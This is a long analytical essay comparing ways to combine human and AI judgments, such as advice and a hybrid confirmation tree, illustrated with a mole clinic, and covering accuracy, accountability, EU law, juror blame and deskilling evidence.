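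Suppose instead that the clinic's dermatologists also find the software's low-confidence moles harder, and are right on 60% of those and 80% of the others. Sending the low-confidence half to one dermatologist would then reduce overall accuracy from the software's 80% to 77.5%. Routing helps only if people do better than the algorithm on the cases where its confidence is low. Better calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it can make the confidence percentages more accurate without showing which cases a person would get right.

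Shi and colleagues also found a reason to collect people's answers before showing them any advice. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that chose from three of Sonnet's suggested answers were right only 20.6% of the time. Accuracy across all items barely differed. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so some of the drop may have other causes. But a person's answer is most useful to a combination when the AI is wrong, and those were the items on which committees did worse with suggestions.

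### The case against collecting people's answers

Agarwal and colleagues, the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, doubt that it is worth collecting people's answers to combine with an algorithm's. They worry that people may misreport their confidence strategically. For example, a dermatologist who knows that the formula weighs confidence might claim 99% to win the argument. If many do this, the formula will come to give everyone's confidence less weight, including that of honest colleagues. The economists raise this as a possibility but don't test it. They also argue that a well-designed system that only passes information from the algorithm to people does almost as well.

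One way to design a system that combines human and AI judgments is to estimate V(x), the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the algorithm's probability x that a statement is true. Someone who always followed the algorithm would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The system should automate the decision when V(x) is lower than that and leave it to a person otherwise. The shape of V also determines how much the system should tell the person about x. If V is convex (bends upwards), people do best on average when they see the exact probability.

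The economists estimated from the experiment's first stage that people should have followed GPT-4o whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. When it gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had information that its estimate didn't capture. Because the curve was approximately convex, the best policy was to automate the cases below 33% or above 69% and show people the exact probability for the rest. A second stage, with 2,000 people, tested this policy against alternatives.

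| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without seeing the probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

The economists then calculated that a statistical formula using both the AI's probability and the person's own stated probability could reach 75.3% accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points above the best policy.

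A defender of independent judgment could fairly object to the 75.3% because the people in that calculation had already seen the AI's probability. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% probability, and no formula can recover what they would have learned by looking harder. But the loss is probably small. The economists estimate that seeing the AI's probability made people's private information point to the right answer only 0.1 points less often.

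The defender can also point out that these policies never use more than one person per case. If people are right 68.9% of the time, the AI is right 73.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, an HCT would reach 78.9%. With tie-breakers like those in the ten datasets, who often made the same mistakes as the algorithm, it would reach only about 75.3%, which matches the formula's accuracy. It would also need 1.4 people per statement, about three times as many as the best policy.

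The objection is weaker where a person must judge every case. Without automation, advised people were right 73.3% of the time across both stages, so the formula would add 2 points. The HCT also leaves less room for strategic reporting, because people answer only yes or no and can't exaggerate a percentage. They could still misreport their judgment, however. An unsure dermatologist who expects the software to return "benign" could answer "malignant" just to get a second opinion, and a hurried one could give the answer they expect from the software to avoid a dispute.

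Once the clear cases were automated, hiding the AI's probability lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not a significant difference. The experiment therefore gives little reason to object to unaided judgment, but it suggests reserving people for cases where they have information the algorithm lacks. Such cases are becoming rarer. The economists predict that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people and be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the model alone.

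### What each method needs

The more sophisticated methods make better use of each person's time, but they need records that a clinic may not have. Berger and colleagues argue that the HCT has an advantage here because it can start without training data.

| Method | Past cases with known outcomes | Confidence | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCT | None to start, some to check that it works | None | One or two |
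| Confidence weighting | Answers and confidence from people and the algorithm | From both, higher when more accurate | One |
| Pooled diagnoses | Ranked lists from people and models | Rank takes its place | One or more |
| Routing | Answers from both, especially where the algorithm's confidence is low | From the algorithm | None for clear cases, one or more for the rest |
| Disclosure with automation | People's decisions after seeing the algorithm's probability | Calibrated, from the algorithm | None for clear cases, one for the rest |

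Known outcomes are the hardest requirement for the mole clinic to meet, because it has no laboratory reports on the moles it leaves in place. Before letting a formula or the software close a case, the clinic needs to know how often a confident judgment of "benign" is wrong. To find out, it would have to follow patients for years after judging their moles benign, or have several specialists review a sample of those moles.

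The records also go out of date. In the DeepMind study, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. A formula with weights from the first round would have given people too little influence by the end, and a new version of the AI could mean the same weights give them too much. An HCT has no weights to update, but it can also become the wrong choice if the software improves and the dermatologists don't.

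## Who answers for the decision in each arrangement?

Hospitals and courts keep people involved partly so that somebody can answer for the result. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues point out that society can hold a human expert accountable, legally and ethically, but not an algorithm. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues write that the HCT "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one person approves each final answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, makes a similar claim for AI and human readers whose disagreements go to arbitration.

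Whether the claim is true depends on what accountability means. A patient might want to know who had the power to decide, who can explain the decision, who is legally liable for any harm, and whether a record shows what happened. An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others.

### When the decision is right

Suppose the dark mole is malignant and the clinic removes it, so the patient has no grounds to sue. In the advisor arrangement, one dermatologist decided whether to remove it. That dermatologist can explain the choice, but if they saw "malignant" on the screen before looking closely at the mole, they may not know how much it influenced them. The record may contain only the final answer, unless the clinic uses the two-step form.

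When the first dermatologist and the software in an HCT both answer "malignant", nobody has the power to decide alone. If the dermatologist had answered "benign", a colleague would have decided. But the dermatologist's explanation is more trustworthy than one given after seeing the software's advice, because it can't be a justification of the software's suggestion. The clinic also has a better record, because the procedure requires it to collect each answer separately.

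Explaining the decision is harder when the first dermatologist answers "benign" and a colleague sides with the software. The first dermatologist, who probably knows the patient, then has to recommend an operation they thought unnecessary, for reasons they haven't heard. If errors are independent, the clinic's tie-breakers would correctly overrule the first dermatologist on about 17 moles in 100, so this would happen every day. The clinic could ask tie-breakers to write down their reasons and show those reasons to the first dermatologist once the case is closed.

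### When the decision is wrong

If a dermatologist advised by software leaves a melanoma in place, the decision was clearly the dermatologist's, because they had the power to remove it. Their explanation may still be poor. If the software warned of cancer, the dermatologist has to explain why the warning seemed wrong. If the dermatologist first thought the mole was malignant and then deferred to the software, the real reason may be that the software is usually right. That is a sensible reason for a policy of deferring, but it doesn't explain why this patient's mole seemed benign.

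In an HCT, the first dermatologist, the tie-breaker or both could have approved the wrong answer. The table shows how the clinic's cases would close if errors were independent.

| How the case closed | Moles per 100 | Dermatologists who gave the final answer | Dermatologists who gave the other answer | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dermatologist and software agreed | 62 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
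| Tie-breaker sided with the software | 21 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Tie-breaker sided with the first dermatologist | 17 | 2 | 0 | 7.2 |

A person approved every answer, but only one dermatologist did so for 83 of the 100 moles. For 21 of those 83, another dermatologist had said the opposite.

When the first dermatologist and the software both answer "benign", the clinic sends the patient home without anyone reviewing the two answers together and approving the result. The dermatologist gives an answer without knowing whether the case will end there. If the mole is malignant, the dermatologist is responsible for misreading it and would have made the same mistake working alone. But whoever decided that one reading and a matching output were enough, and whoever set the threshold that determines how often the software flags a cancer the dermatologist missed, should have to answer for the rule they approved.

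A first dermatologist who was right and lost the vote is in a worse position, because they believe a patient has cancer and the basic HCT gives them no way to object. A right to insist on their own answer would solve this, but only 4.2 of the 21 overruled answers were correct, so using it every time would do more harm than good. It would do less harm to let them send a case to a third dermatologist if they can give a written reason, such as something the patient told them that the photograph doesn't show.

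The tie-breaker has the most power but may have less information than anyone else. Hiding the first dermatologist's reasoning keeps the second opinion independent, but the tie-breaker can then reject a good argument without hearing it. The clinic can share facts about the patient, but a reason such as "the border is irregular" usually reveals which answer the dermatologist chose.

One compromise is to show the tie-breaker both sides' reasons without saying which came from the software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a similar experiment. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women and saw the first reader's marks, but for half of the cases they didn't know whether the first reader was a person or an AI. Another option is for the tie-breaker to record an answer, read the reasons and then confirm or change it. Either way,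 one person would have considered everything before deciding, which is what many patients probably expect. But the tie-breaker would be taking advice again, with the problems that the London screening study found among its arbitrators.

An HCT therefore makes it easier to trace who gave which answer, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone both knew the relevant facts and had the power to act on them. The advisor arrangement gives one person both the facts and the power, at least formally.

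### Blame without control

However, a person with formal power over a decision may have little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often take the blame for automated systems they barely control. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

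Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters, one of which had helped set off the accident. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, and about the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

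An advised dermatologist has more control than those operators did, because she can examine the mole herself and treat the software's output as only one piece of evidence. In the ten datasets that compared advice with the HCT, people rejected most of the advice they disagreed with, so the algorithm had limited control over their decisions. Elish's argument becomes more relevant if the clinic schedules too many patients for anyone to examine a mole properly, or buys software that fails on dark skin and doesn't tell its staff. Only the dermatologist would sign the decisions, even though other people had made it hard to decide well.

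Under the HCT, the tie-breaker is the one at risk of unfair blame. Tie-breakers see only cases on which a colleague and the software disagreed, and many of those are hard. If the clinic's tie-breakers resembled those in the ten datasets, they would be wrong on about 38% of the moles they judged, compared with 30% for the first dermatologists, even though the two groups are equally skilled. A manager who compared these error rates would blame the senior staff. The clinic could avoid this by also sending tie-breakers some undisputed cases and comparing everyone on those.

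### Does human oversight work?

Elish is concerned that people take blame for systems they can't control. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines laws and policies that assume people can control such systems. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of those 7 defines the term precisely.

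Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, but American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. Judges have also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The second flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it makes a bad algorithm look safe and lets the vendor and the agency blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

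The evidence on advice only partly supports the first point. People handle advice badly, but they still usually decide better with it than without it. An agency that gives algorithmic advice to judges who previously decided without it may therefore improve its decisions, even if the judges oversee the algorithm poorly. Green's criticism is much stronger when an agency uses human oversight to justify an algorithm that would be unacceptable without that oversight.

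An HCT avoids part of the first flaw, because nobody has to judge whether the algorithm's answer is good. It doesn't address the second, because a poor algorithm would still get a vote on every case, and having one or two people involved would still reassure the public. The people also couldn't notice a pattern in the algorithm's mistakes if they never saw its answers, so somebody else would have to check the records.

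Courts might also object to that vote. Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. In an HCT, a risk score and a second judge could together overrule the judge who heard the case. That would be hard to defend on the grounds that the first judge had discretion.

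Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. The proposal suits both arrangements because it places responsibility on the people who chose the algorithm and the rule. The clinic's justification might include why agreement closes a case, how many cancers both parties are expected to miss, and who can change the threshold.

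### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, in Article 14. The text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
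- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 singles out automation bias as a concern for systems that give people recommendations, so its drafters clearly had the advisor arrangement in mind. But it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the bias. This may achieve little, since videos about the weaknesses of medical AI made no difference in the mammography pilot. The first person in an HCT isn't exposed to the bias.

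The power to override is harder to provide in an HCT. An advised dermatologist can override the software at any time, but the first dermatologist in an HCT can only trigger a second opinion. The clinic could probably satisfy Article 14 by making the tie-breaker or a senior colleague the official overseer and letting them reopen any case, even one where the first dermatologist and the software agreed. No court has tested this, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

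The EU postponed Article 14 this year. The original law would have applied in full by August 2027. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which include many medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the mole clinic is private and buys its software early enough, Article 14 may not cover it for years.

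### Two people and a face

One paragraph of Article 14 does require a second person when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another biometric feature. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of the two can be the person operating the system, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm.

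This looks like an agreement rule, but unlike in an HCT, either person can block any action by refusing to agree with the software. The rule also covers only matches, so nobody has to check when the software fails to recognise someone.

The two-person rule is much stricter than an HCT, as the clinic's accuracies show. Suppose the software correctly flags 80% of true matches and wrongly flags 20% of strangers, and each person is right 70% of the time. If errors were independent, an HCT would act on 82.6% of the true matches and 17.4% of the strangers. The two-person rule would act on only 39.2% of the true matches, but on just 1.8% of the strangers. Real verifiers would probably confirm more of both, because they know the software has found a match. That knowledge acts as advice, so their judgments aren't independent, and the London police example shows how easily people believe such matches.

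### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are several exceptions, including explicit consent. According to official guidance quoted by Green, an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities wrote that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely rubber-stamped it.

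The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. It could argue that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law, with nobody responsible for an automated decision. It therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't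 know about it.

The judgment makes the advisor arrangement legally awkward when the algorithm is good. Suppose a bank's loan officers and software are as accurate as the clinic's dermatologists and software, and the officers are as poor at telling good advice from bad as people in the ten datasets. The officers would make the fewest mistakes by accepting the software's answer in about 90% of disagreements. But an officer who does that draws strongly on the software, so the bank may have to choose between accurate decisions and decisions a court would recognise as human.

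An HCT should be safer under Article 22 because the first officer decides without seeing the algorithm's answer and so can't rubber-stamp it. The bank could refuse an application only if at least one officer had independently decided to refuse it. An officer could still refuse every application without reading any of them, so the bank would have to show that officers had actually read them.

The European Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appears to drop this change. The proposal was part of the same package as the AI Act amendments, but by June the two had "diverged sharply", according to Truth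 on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

### Whom jurors blame

None of these rules determines who is legally liable when a patient is harmed. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold the developers of medical AI liable, which leaves liability with the clinician who made the final decision. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for a harmful outcome involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

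In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine being jurors in the trial of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's answer varied. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable.

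| Missed diagnosis | AI had flagged it | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

Some participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the brain bleed case, this reduced the share who blamed a radiologist for contradicting the AI from 72.9% to 48.8%. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI at all. However, agreeing with an AI that missed the problem too seems to give radiologists little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

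If real jurors react similarly, dermatologists who get the software's advice have a reason to remove every mole that either they or the software considers malignant. At the clinic, they would miss about 12 cancers per 100 moles, and the software would have flagged about 8 of those. Removing every mole flagged by either would reduce the missed cancers to 3, but needless removals would rise from about 12 to 22, and overall accuracy would barely change. The experiments covered only missed diagnoses, so they can't show whether jurors would punish a doctor for unnecessary surgery.

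The HCT would miss fewer than 4 cancers that the software had flagged, about half as many as dermatologists advised by the software would miss. Jurors in those cases might be impressed that two dermatologists had separately judged the mole benign, or appalled that the clinic's software had flagged the cancer and nobody had told the doctors. The HCT would also miss about 2 cancers that the first dermatologist had flagged, and the patient's lawyer would want to show the jury the record of that flag.

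A second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, comes closer to testing the arrangement itself. Its 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group heard that the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist in the other version, where the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

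The radiologist in the second version had been wrong twice and had still ignored a correct warning, so the participants must have been giving credit for care rather than accuracy. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants doctors to answer before they see advice. But it doesn't test an agreement rule, because the same person did both readings in the "double read". AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

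In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) review several older studies with similar findings, in which students judged doctors who had harmed a patient through a wrong diagnosis. The students blamed doctors less for following a computer's wrong advice than for going against its correct advice. In one experiment, doctors who followed the computer and were right also got less credit than doctors who were right without one. People seem to divide both praise and blame between the doctor and the machine, although only the doctor can be taken to court.

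All of these experiments concern advice. None tested jurors' views of a first reader who was overruled, a tie-breaker, or a case that closed because a person and an algorithm agreed. Researchers could easily test these by telling mock jurors about the same missed melanoma and varying only how the clinic reached its decision.

### Will patients and citizens accept it?

Nurek and Kostopoulou also ran their own experiment, in which 730 British adults imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain. A computer program recommended a test to rule out a serious disease, and the doctor either ordered it or didn't. When the test was non-invasive, people were about 20 points more satisfied, on a 100-point scale, with a doctor who followed the recommendation. When the doctor had rejected the recommendation, satisfaction was about 16 points lower if the disease turned out to be serious than if it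 turned out to be harmless. At the end, only 7.5% thought that doctors should never use such programs.

This doesn't show that patients want doctors to follow a computer's advice. Following the advice always meant getting an extra test, and worried patients may just like tests. The participants were even more satisfied when the recommended test was invasive. They were also unusually well educated, with four-fifths holding a degree.

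People are more wary of giving power to an algorithm in politics. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked 572 people to judge different ways of setting the EU's annual budget. Participants considered the existing process, run by politicians, the most democratic. When politicians chose among an AI's suggestions, participants rated the process and its results about as highly as those of the existing system. They tended to see decisions made by an AI alone as illegitimate.

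That combination of politicians and AI was a form of advice, so we can't infer from it whether people would accept an HCT. An advised doctor always makes the final decision, whereas the clinic's HCT would overrule the first dermatologist on 21 moles in 100, with one of the two opposing votes coming from the software. Patients might welcome the second opinion, or they might object that a machine had helped to outvote the only doctor who had met them.

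## What happens to skill and attention over time?

Most of the comparisons so far lasted one session. Warren and colleagues report that even in the London screening study, only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, so the results show how people treat unfamiliar software. A clinic would use its software every day for years, and its dermatologists could become better or worse at judging moles in that time.

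Both arrangements depend on that skill. If the clinic's dermatologists slipped from 70% to 65% accuracy when working alone, and nothing else changed, the accuracy of advised dermatologists would drop from 75.4% to 71.9%, and the HCT's would drop from 82.6% to 78.7%. The HCT would lose slightly more because its tie-breakers would be worse too.

### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known evidence that advice erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived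 with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence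 in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking.

The detection rate with AI is also hard to explain. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though the difference was not significant. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the endoscopists lost so much skill that the software couldn't make up for it, or something unrelated to AI lowered detection whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suspect that the trials exaggerate the software's benefit because the doctors working without it had already lost skill.

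*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced ones, did not decline significantly. The first is a weak objection, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the number varies so much between patients that the drop could be chance. Advanced adenomas did not decline at all, so any lost skill probably concerned smaller growths. The detection rate also fell much more among the five women in the group, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%.

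In their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other letter-writers, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials. That seems right, because the study gives good reason to look for lost skill but doesn't reliably show how much there is.

### Longer studies

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no loss of skill in a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which followed one hospital for three years after it put similar software in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from matched patients. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others showed no significant change. This is some evidence that people can learn from advice. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the study can't separate these from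 the software's effect without a group who never used it. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the research team included some of the software's developers.

A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more large adenomas there. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Sicker patients may instead have ended up in the rooms without AI, since patients weren't assigned at random and matching can't correct for every difference.

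Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, report a much larger study of American veterans' hospitals. Unlike in Poland, adenoma detection rose after doctors got the software, from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites. At 97 other sites, it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. But the study has no record of which colonoscopies used the software, so it can't show how well these doctors detect adenomas without it.

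Outside medicine, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. However, their system did the work for them, which is more than an adviser does.

In short experiments, effects appear within minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did arithmetic and reading exercises with AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had help. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so it is more likely that they stopped trying as hard.

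Whether people learn from an AI seems to depend on what it gives them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) reports two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. Those whose assistant explained the current state of the problem tended to do better later on their own, while those whose assistant supplied the next move did worse. People who ask for the next move may just be worse at the game, but the pattern is discouraging for software that displays only a verdict such as "malignant". Better design may limit the harm without producing a benefit. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people whose assistant prompted them to reflect on how they were using it scored about as well unaided as people who had never had AI.

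### Does unaided practice protect skill?

Berger and colleagues suggest that the HCT could protect human thinking from too much AI influence, since the first dermatologist judges every mole unaided, but they did not measure this. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* makes the same argument for radiologists who read a scan before seeing the software's marks. If the HCT does offer this protection, two-step advice should offer it too.

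In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that this is enough, because its endoscopists already did plenty of it. After the software arrived, they did 648 colonoscopies without it, nearly half of their total for that period and not far short of the 795 they had done in the earlier period. If they really got worse, lack of practice can hardly be the reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that people who are used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it.

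The HCT should help if skills fade through disuse. It may not help if people lose focus when they expect someone or something else to catch their mistakes, because an HCT gives the first dermatologist that expectation.

### Trying less hard when someone else will check

There is some direct evidence that people search less well when they expect help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman in which this happened with breast screening software. Doctors in the kidney trial who knew that GPT-5's suggestion was coming also gave worse first answers than doctors working alone, though the difference may have been due to chance. The help came from software in both cases, so a first dermatologist who expects a colleague to settle disputes might behave differently.

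The simulated HCTs don't include this effect, because they use answers from people who answered without a tie-breaker. The London study includes some of it, because its first readers worked in ordinary double reading and knew that a second person would look at every mammogram.

At the clinic, the HCT could tolerate a fair drop in the first dermatologist's effort. If that dermatologist's accuracy fell to 65% and the tie-breaker's stayed at 70%, the HCT would still be right on 80.7% of moles. It would remain more accurate than the software until the first dermatologist's accuracy fell to about 63%, and more accurate than advice until it fell to about 51%, which is close to guessing. A careless tie-breaker would do as much damage as an equally careless first dermatologist, but would have less reason to be careless, because nobody checks the tie-breaker's answer.

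The clinic might notice the drop in effort, because disputes would rise from 38 to 41 per 100 moles. A screening programme would have more trouble noticing, because a reader who clears every mammogram without looking is right more than 99% of the time and seldom disagrees with software that also clears most women. The programme could catch this by slipping in mammograms from women already known to have cancer.

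### What anyone learns from a disagreement

People need feedback on their mistakes to learn from them, and Wolczynski and colleagues note that professionals often get it very late or never. In the basic HCT, the first dermatologist gets none. The clinic could report the outcome of each dispute, but the tie-breaker's decision does not reliably show who was right. The clinic's tie-breakers are right 80% of the time when they overrule the first dermatologist, but only 58% of the time when they uphold the first dermatologist's decision. With tie-breakers like those in the ten datasets, these figures would be about 70% and 49%, so a dermatologist would learn nothing from being upheld. The dermatologist would also never hear about the 6 errors shared with the AI, because those cases cause no dispute.

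Laboratory reports are better feedback, and the clinic should send them to everyone who judged the mole. But the reports show needless removals and not missed cancers, so under either arrangement, dermatologists could learn over the years to remove too few moles. This is an inference, but the clinic could guard against the risk with practice sets that include missed cancers. It shouldn't expect quick results. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%.

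### What tie-breakers learn from seeing only disputes

Tie-breakers who know which answer came from the software may gradually come to trust one side too much, because disputed cases are a misleading sample of each side's work. The clinic's first dermatologists are right on 70% of all moles but only 37% of the disputed ones. A senior colleague who sees only disputed moles could easily conclude that the first dermatologists are unreliable and start siding with the software every time, which would make the HCT no more accurate than the software alone.

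In screening, by contrast, it's reasonable to expect arbitrators to become more dismissive of flags over time, though the London study was too short to show it. Nearly all the flags that London's arbitrators dismissed were false alarms, so an arbitrator who dismissed flags without much thought would nearly always be right, and any missed cancer might not appear for years. In a survey of 124 endoscopists from the veterans' study, half felt that similar software for colonoscopy raised too many false alarms, while a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

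A tie-breaker who sees neither answer, as in the strict HCT, has no side to favour. Rotating the role would also help, because a dermatologist who is the first reader on most days sees ordinary moles as well as disputed ones.

### How independence fades

Even if everyone stays skilled and attentive, the person and the software may start to make the same mistakes, which would remove much of the HCT's advantage. This can happen in two ways, and hiding the screen doesn't prevent either.

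The software can learn the dermatologists' mistakes. Suppose the clinic retrains its software every year on the HCT's final decisions. About 17 of every 100 would be wrong, including all 6 shared errors, and the software would learn each of them as a correct answer. The next version would be more likely to agree with the dermatologists when they make those mistakes, so fewer of the mistakes would reach a tie-breaker, and the clinic would train the following version on them too. Training only on laboratory results would avoid copying the dermatologists' opinions, but it would leave out every cancer that the clinic failed to remove.

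People can also learn from software outside the clinic. A dermatologist who discusses difficult moles with a chatbot at home brings what they learn from it to work. If the chatbot and the clinic's software have similar blind spots, the dermatologist's "unaided" judgment may share them. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who used language models produced less varied ideas, and they worry that such models will make people's knowledge more alike. It is still a guess that diagnoses will also become less varied.

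People may also become more likely to agree with an AI over time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a four-week study in which the share of participants' messages that simply agreed with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. Participants judged misinformation better while they could talk to the AI, but they did not get better at judging it alone.

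The clinic couldn't tell from the number of disputes whether the dermatologists' errors were becoming less independent of the software's. Disputes fall when the two share more errors, but they also fall when the dermatologists improve. If the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and errors stayed independent, disputes would fall from 38 to 32 per 100 moles.

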